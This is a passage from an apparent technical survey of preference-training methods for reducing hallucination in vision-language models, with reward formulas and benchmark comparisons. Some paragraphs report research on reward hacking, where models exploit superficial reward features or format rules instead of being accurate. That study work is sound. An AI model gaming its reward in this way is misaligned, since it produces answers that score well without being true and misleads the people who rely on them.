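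The captions let the reward model do part of the visual check by reading. If an answer describes a rider and all five captions describe a parked motorcycle, the reward model can spot the conflict without understanding the picture. But captions are short and mainly cover the most obvious content, so it could still miss an invented clock on the back wall. The method also requires training images that people have already described.

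The team added fixed rules to the learned score. On questions with a known answer, a correct choice earns 2 points and a wrong one earns nothing. An unfinished answer loses 8 points. The length term is

length term = c × (tokens in the answer) / 896

where c is −10 for general questions and −40 for requests for a detailed description. At −40, an extra 100 tokens cost about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size corresponds to a 99% chance of winning a comparison, so the extra text would have to be very good to pay for itself. For complex reasoning questions c is +2.5, which makes the "penalty" a small bonus for longer answers.

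Giving the reward access to the right answer seems to reduce reward hacking more generally. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of several sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. When the reward depended only on the form of the output and favoured refusals, a stronger model acting as judge classed 42.6% of the 2B model's answers and 18.3% of the 32B model's as reward hacking. Also checking for keywords from a reference answer reduced these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%. Adding a crude keyword check for visual evidence raised the 2B model's figure slightly, to 27.7%. These rewards were mostly simple rules, not models of human preference, so the figures do not carry over to LLaVA-RLHF. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a recent system, ContextRL, that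 still uses this approach, giving its reward model complete reference solutions.

### What reinforcement learning added

Sun and colleagues' results look very different depending on the baseline:

| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 81.0 | 1.55 | 76% | 76.0 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67% | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68% | 81.5 |
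| LLaVA 13B | 84.9 | 1.11 | 84% | 77.1 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57% | 81.9 |

LLaVA-RLHF hallucinates much less than the original LLaVA, but all of the improvement comes from better fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning barely changed the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, adding one hallucinated answer out of 96 for the smaller model and two for the larger. For the 13B model, the gain from the data is probably smaller than it looks, because the benchmark uses questions that the original 13B LLaVA got wrong.

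The MMHal-Bench score could rise while the hallucination rate stayed flat because more informative answers also score higher. An answer with a hallucination gets 0 to 2 points, and an answer without one gets 3 to 6. Some answers may also have contained fewer errors but still at least one, which would not change the rate. The 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench claimed in the abstract is over "other baselines"; the improvement over LLaVA-SFT+ 13B was 4%.

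On POPE, F1 fell by about one point for both model sizes. The 7B model's share of "yes" answers dropped from 47.1% to 41.8%, further below the correct share of 50%, so reinforcement learning made it less likely to confirm objects that were there.

The clear gain was in helpfulness. Most of it came from LLaVA-Bench's complex reasoning questions, where the 7B model's score rose from 95.0 to 109.5. On detailed descriptions, which depend more on the image, the score rose only from 74.6 to 79.0. One of the paper's examples of a more helpful answer shows that such answers can add details the image may not support. LLaVA-SFT+ gives the location of a photo as the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF gives it as George Bush Intercontinental and adds that a sign shows the airport's name, although the reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming visitors to Houston.

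With these repairs, Fact-RLHF raised the 7B model's MMHal-Bench score to 2.1, compared with 1.8 under standard RLHF. The experiment does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the fixed rules, so the length penalty may account for part of the gain. In a later comparison in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), LLaVA-RLHF did far worse than a DPO-trained LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench, though the two used different base models and data.

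### FGAIF: a reward for each part of the answer

LLaVA-RLHF's reward model gives one score to a whole answer. If a description has nine correct statements and one that mentions a cat not in the image, the score does not indicate which statement PPO should discourage. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) keeps PPO but replaces the single score with separate rewards for each part of the answer and each type of error.

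AI models supply all the labels. A 7B LLaVA model describes an image, and a program splits the description into sub-sentences. ChatGPT then breaks each one into simple claims about the existence of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, "a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it" yields the claims that there is a couch, there is a cat, the couch is red, the couch is velvet, and the cat is lying on the couch. LLaVA-1.5 checks each claim against the image. If it rejects any claim of a given type, the sub-sentence gets a hallucination label for that type. Jing and Du argue that a model is less likely to hallucinate when it checks a short claim than when it writes a description. That is plausible, but LLaVA-1.5's errors still end up in the labels.

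With labels from 3,500 COCO images, they trained three reward models, one for each type of error. During PPO, the policy receives a reward at the last token of each sub-sentence:

reward = −(w_o · r_o + w_a · r_a + w_r · r_r)

Here r_o, r_a and r_r are the three models' outputs for hallucinated objects, attributes and relations, and the w's are fixed weights. PPO can therefore penalise the sub-sentence that mentions the cat without penalising the other nine.

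Jing and Du then removed one component at a time:

| Version | CHAIRi | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reward models | 3.9% | 83.4 | 36% |
| Without objects | 4.7% | 81.5 | 56% |
| Without attributes | 4.1% | 82.4 | 45% |
| Without relations | 4.2% | 82.6 | 44% |
| One reward model for whole answers | 4.7% | 81.4 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 81.0 | 67% |

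The single reward model also learned from AI labels, yet training with it was barely better than using no reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence in the paper that coarse scoring limited LLaVA-RLHF. The object model contributed the most of the three. It is unclear from this comparison whether the gain came from locating errors or from separating their types, because the single reward model did neither.

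The fall from 67% to 36% on MMHal-Bench is too large to be chance, but the measure may be unreliable. MiniGPT-4 had the lowest rate in the same tests, 24%, although it did worse than FGAIF on CHAIR and POPE and had done badly on AMBER. The CHAIR results are less dramatic, and Jing and Du do not report coverage. Their reward contains nothing for mentioning more of the image, and FGAIF's answers were less than a third as long as the original LLaVA's. They were slightly longer than those of LLaVA-RLHF 7B, though, so brevity does not explain FGAIF's lead over that model.

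Jing and Du did not compare FGAIF with DPO. Their experiments support using detailed rewards rather than coarse ones in PPO, but do not show whether DPO could have used the same labels equally well.

### Scoring new answers

A reward model can score answers generated after the annotators have finished their work. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, trained on 10,000 human comparisons, scored roughly 250,000 answers over about 500 steps with a batch size of 512.

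How useful this is depends on how accurate the scores are for unfamiliar answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the reward models that hardly needed the image picked the better answer in 91.4% of pairs from the dataset they had trained on, but in only 68.1% of pairs from the other two datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Giving more weight to training pairs that a text-only reward model got wrong raised accuracy on the other two datasets to 78.5%.

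A developer can also reuse a trained reward model. Sun and colleagues trained both sizes of policy with a reward model initialised from the same 13B model. A reward model can also pick the best of several sampled answers or filter training data. Sun and colleagues tried filtering by discarding 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data based on the reward model's scores. The LLaVA-Bench score rose by less than one point, and scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers suspected that the reward model was too weak, and that the filtered data still contained no examples of what not to say.

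The human comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF can also be reused, and doing so doesn't require a reward model. *DA-DPO* (2026) uses them directly as preference pairs to train LLaVA-1.5.

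## M-HalDetect: the same labels used with and without a reward model

In 2023, researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, used the same human labels to train a vision-language model directly and to train a reward model, which they used to choose among sampled answers. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, has labels on individual passages, so it is much more detailed than the whole-answer comparisons used to train LLaVA-RLHF.

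### Labels on passages

The team took 4,000 COCO images and had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each. Annotators then marked the parts of every sentence as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. Analysis means subjective interpretation, such as a remark about the mood of a scene. The labels cover invented objects, wrong descriptions of real objects and wrong relations between them. About 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated.

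Most sentences with an error were either wrong throughout or wrong in just a few words. When only a few words were wrong, a label on the whole sentence would also penalise a lot of accurate text. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) makes a similar criticism of newer reinforcement learning methods that give each answer a single reward.

Annotators did not always agree on where an error begins and ends. If a description mentions a "red wooden bench" and the bench is green, one person may mark only "red" and another the whole phrase. *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx, 2024) puts annotator agreement on the class of a passage at about 86%, roughly the most to expect from a classifier trained on these labels. Researchers still use the dataset to test hallucination detectors, as in *VIB-Probe* (2026).

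### Fine-grained DPO

M-HalDetect contains no preference pairs, so the team changed the DPO loss to work on single segments. They called the result fine-grained direct preference optimisation (FDPO). Let s be a segment and h the part of the description that comes before it. The segment's implicit reward is

r̂(s) = β log [ π_θ(s | m, x, h) / π_ref(s | m, x, h) ]

and the loss is

−log σ( r̂(s) ) if s is accurate

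−log σ( −r̂(s) ) if s is inaccurate

Training makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. Segments in the other classes add nothing to the loss, but they still serve as context for later segments. The segments do not overlap, so one pass through the network gives all their log-probabilities.

For example, a model might write "a brown dog lies on a rug with a cat beside it" for an image with no cat. If training raises the log-probability of the dog segment from −6 to −5 and lowers that of the cat segment from −8 to −12, the segments' implicit rewards are 0.5 and −2 with the team's β of 0.5. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474 for the dog segment and from 0.693 to 0.127 for the cat segment.

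DPO can lower the probability of good answers. FDPO partly protects against this because its loss rises when an accurate segment becomes less probable. For an inaccurate segment, however, FDPO only pushes the probability down and gives the model no replacement text to learn from. RLHF-V provides such text by using human corrections of single phrases.

The team trained only InstructBLIP's Q-Former (the module that connects the image encoder to the language model) and the final output layer. When they tried to train the whole language model, it overfitted and training became unstable. The setup had the advantage that InstructBLIP had generated all the descriptions, so it learned from its own mistakes.

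### What is lost without a pair

As *Direct Preference Optimization* explains, the β log Z term in an answer's reward cancels only because the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. FDPO never subtracts two rewards. If r(s) is the true reward of a segment, the optimal policy satisfies

r̂(s) = r(s) − β log Z(m, x, h)

where Z now also depends on the preceding text. FDPO leaves out the last term, which amounts to assuming that Z is 1 everywhere. It therefore has the form of DPO without the derivation, and nothing guarantees that it leads to the policy that RLHF would find.

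A small example shows the effect of the missing term. Suppose only two continuations are possible, an accurate one with a reward of 1 and an inaccurate one with a reward of −1, and β is 0.5. If the reference model already picks the accurate one 90% of the time, Z is about 6.7, and the optimal implicit rewards are about 0.05 for the accurate continuation and −1.95 for the inaccurate one. If it picks the accurate one only 10% of the time, Z is about 0.86, and the optimal implicit rewards are about 1.1 and −0.9. The right amount of change therefore depends on how reliable the model already was. FDPO does not account for this, so it keeps raising the probability of an accurate segment that starts at 90%, even though that probability has little room to rise.

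Later work on text models shows that this need not be fatal. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, analysed a loss of the same form for whole answers. If a and b are the implicit rewards of a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, then

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b

The logarithm of the left side is the sum of the two separate losses, and the logarithm of 1 + e^(b−a) is the DPO loss. The sum is therefore always greater than the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. This argument does not apply directly to M-HalDetect, where accurate and inaccurate segments usually follow different text. Even with shared prompts, the plain version did worse than DPO in Jung and colleagues' experiments, but it matched DPO once they subtracted a running average from the implicit rewards.

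Two other methods deal with the missing term. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares each answer's implicit reward with a reference point, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It matched or beat DPO on text models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using only good/bad labels. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to estimate the term for each prompt, and reports better results than KTO. All this work came after FDPO, so the Scale AI team had no such correction to try, though one might well have improved FDPO's results.

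### The reward model and best-of-n

For the other half of the experiment, the team turned InstructBLIP into a classifier of its own descriptions. When it only had to separate accurate from inaccurate text, it classified 83.9% of segments and 79.2% of whole sentences correctly. With analysis as a third class, those figures were 77.2% and 71.4%. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much. In a test with different amounts of training data, accuracy rose only from 73.8% with a quarter of the training set to 74.9% with all of it.

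To choose among new descriptions, the team used sentence-level classifiers as the reward model. Segments would be more precise, but annotators had marked their boundaries, and a new description has no such markings. Whitehead and colleagues later tested detectors that had to find the hallucinated passages themselves, and counted a prediction only if it overlapped sufficiently with the human marking. The best F1 score was about 33%, compared with 81.6% when the detectors received the boundaries. FDPO avoids this problem because it trains only on text that people have already marked, so it uses the same labels in a finer form than the reward model does.

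Best-of-n selection, which the team also calls rejection sampling, leaves InstructBLIP's weights unchanged. InstructBLIP generates n descriptions of an image, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the best. The score is the average negative log-probability that the text contains no hallucination, so lower is better.

### Results on 50 images

The team tested both methods on 50 COCO images from outside the dataset. People marked the descriptions as before, and the team calculated the share of truthful words, excluding analysis. In the table, "most likely words" means the model always chose the most probable next token (temperature 0), and "random sampling" means it drew tokens according to their probabilities (temperature 1).

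| InstructBLIP version | Truthful content | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, most likely words | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| FDPO ignoring analysis, most likely words | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| FDPO ignoring analysis, random sampling | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| FDPO penalising analysis, most likely words | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| FDPO penalising analysis, random sampling | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| Best of 16 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Best of 64 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
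| Worst of 64 | 0.53 | 1.76 |

The published reductions in hallucination follow from the first column. Untrained InstructBLIP had 29% untruthful content and FDPO had 17%, so the reduction is 12/29, or 41%. Best-of-64 had 13%, a reduction of 16/29, or 55%. The same calculation gives 38% for best-of-16.

FDPO and best-of-16 are practically tied in human judgement, although best-of-16 has a clearly better reward-model score. This would be expected because best-of-16 selects descriptions by that score, and some will score well only because the reward model fails to detect their errors. The returns from more sampling also diminish quickly, as going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the work and adds five points of truthful content.

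The reward model also worked on models whose text it had never seen in training. With best-of-16, truthful content rose from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA and from 47.6% to 70.7% for mPLUG-Owl. The team reports these gains as 15% and 57% reductions in hallucination, but its mPLUG-Owl results work out to a 44% reduction. FDPO can't be applied to other models in this way because it fine-tunes InstructBLIP itself, so each new model would need its own training run.

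### Why penalising analysis backfired

FDPO no longer helped when the team treated text labelled "analysis" as bad. About 70% of the content was truthful, roughly the same as without training, and this dropped to 58% with random sampling.

The team suspects that this has to do with how descriptions end. InstructBLIP often closes with a subjective sentence about the image and then stops. If training makes that sentence less likely, the model may keep describing after it has covered what it can see, and begin to invent details. This is plausible, and it would be a clear case of a loss that lowers the probability of one continuation without specifying which others should become more likely. But the team published no description lengths that would confirm it.

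The prompts may have contributed. Several included explicit requests for the mood or atmosphere of the image, and some for an "overall analysis of the composition, atmosphere, and narrative". Penalising analysis therefore partly meant penalising InstructBLIP for following the prompt.

### How much the comparison can settle

The team did not publish how much the truthful share varies between descriptions. Assuming a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, each average over the 50 images has a margin of error of between five and six points. The improvement from 71% to 83% would then probably be real, but best-of-64's four-point lead over FDPO could easily be chance.

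A bigger limitation is that the team never used the reward model for reinforcement learning, which it named as the next step. The experiment compares training with selection, so it can't show whether PPO with this reward model would have beaten FDPO. Jing and Du's later PPO experiments don't settle this either, because they included no direct method. The team expected best-of-64 to do better than FDPO, because selection can draw on anything the model might write, while FDPO learns only from the descriptions in its training data. For the same reason, the team thought repeated rounds of training and new feedback would be better than the single round it carried out.

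Selection also adds computation to every answer. Best-of-64 generates 64 times as much text as a single description, and the team called it "prohibitively slow" for real use. FDPO needs no extra computation after training, so its tie with best-of-16 is a good result for the direct method.

Later work has reduced the computation needed for selection. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, sample several versions of the next sentence, keep the one that a reward model scores highest, and continue from there. With LLaVA-1.5, five candidates per sentence gave a lower CHAIRi than choosing among 30 complete descriptions. With 30 candidates per sentence, CHAIRi fell from 15.1% to 4.5%, below all the fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5 in their comparison, although several of the figures for those versions came from other papers with unclear settings.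 A description took 14.8 seconds instead of 1.4, which is about 11 times as long rather than 30, because the GPU generates candidates in parallel. The method can also improve a model already trained with DPO. It cut Llama-3.2-Vision's hallucination rate on AMBER from 35.4% to 25.2%.

The Scale AI team also noticed that its trained models' descriptions had become slightly more generic, and perhaps less precise. The human evaluation could not detect this because, like CHAIR, it ignored what a description left out. The team suggested adding separate reward models for informativeness. Mañas and colleagues did something similar, combining their hallucination score with an estimate of coverage. With equal weight on both, LLaVA-1.5's coverage on AMBER rose from 49.3% to 60.8%, while its hallucination rate fell from 31.8% to 25.4%.

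## RLHF-V: learning from human corrections of single phrases

RLHF-V came out a few months after FDPO. Annotators rewrite the wrong phrases in an answer. The original and corrected answers form a preference pair for DPO. Despite its name, RLHF-V uses neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model.

### The case against ranking whole answers

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two descriptions of a clock tower whose clock shows 15:26. One description gives the time as 11:50 and gets the colours of the flags wrong. The other gives the time as 11:20 and puts the flags in the wrong corner of the picture. An annotator would struggle to rank these answers, and whichever one they choose, DPO will treat a wrong time as part of a preferred answer. The model also can't learn the right time from the ranking.

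Even when one answer is clearly better, the ranking does not show why. Yu and colleagues split the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is what people care about, such as accuracy. Y_s covers superficial features that happen to correlate with the preferred answers, such as favourite words. A model that learns these instead of accuracy is reward hacking. Y_n is random variation in wording, like the difference between "a dog lies on a rug" and "there is a rug with a dog on it". It does not bias training, but the model needs more examples to average it out.

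If an annotator changes only the wrong phrases, the two answers share nearly all their wording, so most of Y_n disappears. Yu and colleagues argue that Y_s disappears too, but this is less certain.

### The corrected answers

The team took about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing fine-tuning dataset and some written by GPT-4 to request detailed descriptions. Muffin, the model they planned to train, answered them, and annotators corrected the answers. Corrected answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or about 3,700 corrections in all. The corrections most often concern objects, followed by positions and numbers.

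Another advantage of corrected answers over text from a stronger model is that they stay close to what the trained model can already do. Yu and colleagues tested the alternative by fine-tuning RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its MHumanEval answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They conclude that example answers should match the model's own abilities. But not every correction does, since Muffin's image encoder may be unable to make out the hands of the clock.

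The dataset had grown to about 5,700 corrected answers by January 2024, according to RLHF-V's project page, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback*. The additions include answers from other models, such as Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP, and pictures of artworks, landmarks and written signs. Later projects, such as HSA-DPO, had AI models write the corrections.

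### Dense DPO

Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer, so a corrected token counts no more than any other. Yu and colleagues wanted the corrections to count for more. Their variant, dense direct preference optimisation, replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average:

S(y) = (1/N) · [ sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ · sum of log p over corrected tokens ]

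N = number of unchanged tokens + γ · number of corrected tokens

Here p is the probability the model gives to a token given the image, the prompt and the preceding text. In the rejected answer, the "corrected" tokens are the wrong ones that the annotator replaced. RLHF-V sets the weight γ to 5 and divides by N so that longer answers do not get higher scores. The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO, with β = 0.5.

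Suppose an answer has 60 tokens, of which 6 are corrected. In plain DPO, the corrected tokens carry 6/60 = 10% of the weight. If dense DPO weights each corrected token five times as heavily as the others, N is 54 + 5 × 6 = 84, and the corrected tokens carry 30/84, or about 36%.

These percentages overstate the difference, because plain DPO already concentrates on the corrections when the two answers are nearly identical. Up to the first correction, the answers are the same, so their log-probabilities are equal and cancel when the loss subtracts one answer's implicit reward from the other's. After it, the shared words follow slightly different text, so their contributions will often be similar but no longer cancel exactly.

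Dividing by N also shrinks the margin, so dense DPO keeps training on pairs that plain DPO would nearly ignore. Suppose training has raised the total log-probability of the 6 correct tokens by 3, lowered that of the 6 wrong tokens by 6, and changed nothing else. With β = 0.5, the margin in plain DPO is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and the weight on this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01. In dense DPO, the margin is 0.5 × 5 × 9 / 84 = 0.27, and the weight is still 0.43. If both methods use the same β, a comparison between them tests the division by N along with the extra weight on corrections.

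The weighted average also means that the loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective. DPO's derivation requires the log-probability of the whole answer, and S(y) is not the logarithm of any probability distribution over answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since given token weighting a firmer basis in text-only models by starting from a version of the reinforcement learning objective that already has token weights. The weights are based on which tokens the model attends to when it is asked to compare the two answers.

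Nor does the extra weight prevent likelihood displacement, because the loss still depends only on the difference between the two answers.

### What the 34.8% refers to

Muffin combines the BEiT-3 image encoder with the 13B version of Vicuna. The team first fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with human answers. They then ran dense DPO for seven passes through the corrections, which took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

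The paper's abstract reports that RLHF-V reduced Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8%. This figure covers only object errors on MHumanEval, where the share of answers with such an error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. For errors of all types, the share fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 25.7%.

The team also trained versions without some of the steps, which shows where the improvement came from. The figures are percentages of answers with an error, as judged by people:

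| Training | MHumanEval, all types | Objects | Positions | Numbers | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
| Tuned on VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 58.3 |
| VQAv2, then plain DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| VQAv2, then dense DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 52.1 |

The first column corresponds to 109, 95, 84 and 81 answers with a hallucination, out of 146. Half of the total improvement came from VQAv2, before any training on corrections. Plain DPO lowered the count by another 11, and dense DPO lowered it by 3 more. Yu and colleagues take this last difference as evidence for dense DPO, but three answers could easily be chance. Dense DPO did better than plain DPO by six answers on positions and worse by four on numbers.

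VQAv2, however, did not reduce the object errors behind the headline figure, and plain DPO achieved the whole reduction. This is good evidence that the corrections taught Muffin to invent fewer objects, but not that learning from them required a special loss.

On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell much more steeply, from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. But GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, so it had more chances to get one wrong. In one of the paper's examples, RLHF-V describes a kitchen in three sentences, while GPT-4V covers the cabinets, worktop, floor, appliances and lighting, and adds an extractor hood that isn't there. On MHumanEval, which counts all types of error, GPT-4V did clearly better, at 45.9%.

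The effect on helpfulness was mixed. On LLaVA-Bench, Muffin's score rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed descriptions and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. When Amirloo and colleagues later used the enlarged dataset to train LLaVA-1.6 with plain DPO, the model hallucinated less on MMHal-Bench but mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture.

### Later tests of the extra weight

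*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared plain and dense DPO on LLaVA-1.5, using about 5,000 of RLHF-V's pairs. Plain DPO did better on AMBER's yes/no questions, with an F1 score of 82.1 against 78.5 for the 7B model and 86.9 against 82.3 for the 13B model. It also had a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, but only by two answers for the 7B model and one for the 13B model.

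This test is imperfect too. The researchers ran dense DPO with Yu and colleagues' settings, including a learning rate ten times the one they chose for plain DPO on the 7B model. They were also proposing a competing method, so they had no particular reason to tune dense DPO. Still, the results provide no evidence that dense DPO's small lead on Muffin carries over to other models.

Results from their own method suggest that token weights can help if they depend on the image. The method adds noise to the picture and measures how much the model's score for each token changes. A word like "glass" should depend on the picture much more than "the". The loss gives more weight to image-dependent tokens in the preferred answer, without using the annotators' markings. With the same pairs, this gave the 7B model a hallucination rate of 51.0% on MMHal-Bench, compared with 58.3% for plain DPO and 60.4%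 for dense DPO. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, plain DPO on the corrections hardly changed the rate (29.0% before and 28.1% after), while the image-based weights reduced it to 18.8%.

*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) also uses Dense DPO's weighting, as one part of a larger loss. It starts from RLHF-V's VQAv2-tuned Muffin and RLHF-V's dataset. The loss combines plain DPO, a term that gives extra weight to changed segments, a token-level term and a comparison between the original image and a noisy one. The paper reports a 52.7% lower hallucination rate than DPO alone on Object HalBench with Muffin, but this is the combined effect of all the additions.

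### Corrections compared with rankings

Yu and colleagues compared corrections with rankings by training the model on different amounts of each and measuring hallucination on MHumanEval. The rankings were 2,200 of the human comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF. Training on only 200 corrected answers gave about the same hallucination rate as training on roughly ten times as many rankings. Adding more corrections continued to lower the rate, up to the full 1,400.

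Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since each corrected example contains far more information than a ranking. Two hundred corrected answers include about 530 corrected segments, each with the right wording, whereas a ranking only records which of two answers is better. Correcting an answer also takes more work. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison, and checking a 64-word description and rewriting its errors would presumably cost more. The test therefore shows that training on corrections takes fewer examples, but not how much money it saves.

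The two datasets also differ in which model wrote the answers. The corrections start from Muffin's own answers, while the rankings compare answers from a LLaVA model. Muffin might have learned faster from rankings of its own answers, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

There is also some evidence that corrections introduce a superficial pattern of their own. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on RLHF-V's pairs and on POVID, a dataset in which GPT-4V inserts errors into good answers. In RLHF-V the edited answer is the better one, and in POVID it is the worse one. With LLaVA-1.5 as the base, they got these results on pairs held out of training:

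| Reward model trained on | Correct on RLHF-V | Correct on POVID |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 86% | 12% |
| POVID | 24% | 99% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so each reward model usually picked the wrong answer in the other dataset. The Apple team suspects the models had learned to tell edited text from original text. That would be an example of Y_s, the superficial difference that corrections were supposed to remove. DPO could learn the same pattern from these pairs, although the drop in object errors on MHumanEval shows that Muffin learned more than that.

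### Objects that are typical of a scene

Yu and colleagues also used their test of objects typical of a scene, such as chairs in living rooms, to check whether RLHF-V relied less on language habits. The table gives each model's rates averaged over the four scenes:

| Model | All images | Matching scene | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | 9.2 | 42% |
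| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3% | 23.5% | 5.2 | 28% |
| Qwen-VL | 21.3% | 26.2% | 5.0 | 23% |
| GPT-4V | 5.7% | 10.8% | 5.0 | 88% |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | 1.7 | 43% |

RLHF-V's hallucination rate rises by the fewest percentage points in the matching scene, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the corrections. But its rate is also the lowest to begin with, so even a large relative rise adds few points. The relative rise is 43%, almost the same as LLaVA-1.5's. RLHF-V hallucinates fewer of these objects everywhere, but the test does not show that it has become less prone to hallucinate a chair because the scene is a living room. The comparison also leaves out Muffin itself, so it does not show how much of RLHF-V's low rate comes from the corrections.

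### The comparison with LLaVA-RLHF

The paper presents RLHF-V as better than LLaVA-RLHF despite using 1,400 human-labelled examples instead of 10,000. On MHumanEval, RLHF-V had a hallucination in 55.5% of its answers and LLaVA-RLHF in 72.6%. It is tempting to read this as a win for DPO over PPO with a reward model, but the two systems differ in almost every other respect as well:

| | LLaVA-RLHF | RLHF-V |
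|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | CLIP | BEiT-3 |
| Language model | Vicuna 1.5, 13B | Vicuna 1.0, 13B |
| Fine-tuning before preference training | LLaVA conversations, VQAv2, A-OKVQA, Flickr30k | UniMM-Chat conversations, then VQAv2 |
| Human feedback | 10,000 rankings | 1,400 corrected answers |
| Preference training | Reward model and PPO | Dense DPO |

After VQAv2 tuning and without any preference training, Muffin already had a lower hallucination rate (65.1%) than LLaVA-RLHF. This accounts for 7.5 of the 17.1 points between LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. The other 9.6 points could come from the corrections, from DPO or from how well each base model responds to further training. The test with swapped data keeps the base model fixed, but it compares kinds of feedback and does not involve PPO. LLaVA-RLHF was more helpful on LLaVA-Bench's complex reasoning questions, scoring 111.4 compared with RLHF-V's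 91.6.

Yu and colleagues also applied their data and method to the original LLaVA, which is closer to LLaVA-RLHF's starting point. The number of hallucinations fell by 13.8%, but the share of answers with at least one fell by only 5.9%, compared with 25.7% for Muffin. Muffin's figure is larger partly because it includes the gain from VQAv2, and probably also because the annotators had corrected Muffin's answers, which LLaVA might rarely have given. Even for Muffin, a person rather than the model wrote the corrected phrases, which is the problem that OPA-DPO addresses.

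## HSA-DPO: AI-written corrections weighted by severity

RLHF-V needed people to find and rewrite every wrong phrase. Other groups gave this work to AI models. HA-DPO used GPT-4 for all of it, while HSA-DPO trained an open model to find the errors and had another model rewrite them. HSA-DPO also scores how serious each error is and uses the score in the loss.

### GPT-4 as the corrector

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced hallucination-aware DPO (HA-DPO) in *Beyond Hallucinations*. The model to be trained first described 2,000 images from Visual Genome, where people have annotated each image with an average of about 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relations. GPT-4 then compared each description with the annotations, without seeing the image, and corrected the sentences that conflicted with them.

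This creates a difference in style, because GPT-4 wrote parts of the preferred answer but none of the rejected one. DPO could learn to prefer GPT-4's phrasing, much as the Apple team's reward models seem to have learned to tell edited text from original. GPT-4 therefore rewrote both answers, keeping the errors in the rejected one. Three rewrites gave 6,000 pairs, and questions and answers derived from the descriptions added about 10,000 more. When Zhao and colleagues left out this rewriting, the model lost its fluency during training and eventually repeated the same word or sentence.

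A drawback is that both answers are in GPT-4's words, which the trained model might rarely use. Some of the corrections are also mistaken. On a separate set of images, 89% of the sentences that GPT-4 flagged from the annotations alone were hallucinated. If it did equally well on the training images, about one in nine of its corrections changed a sentence that was already accurate.

The most striking result is MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random questions, which rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. But the original model had answered "yes" to 98.7% of them, so much of the gain could have come just from answering "no" more often. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 79.8% to 81.5% on the adversarial questions. In detailed descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

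### Training a detector and building pairs

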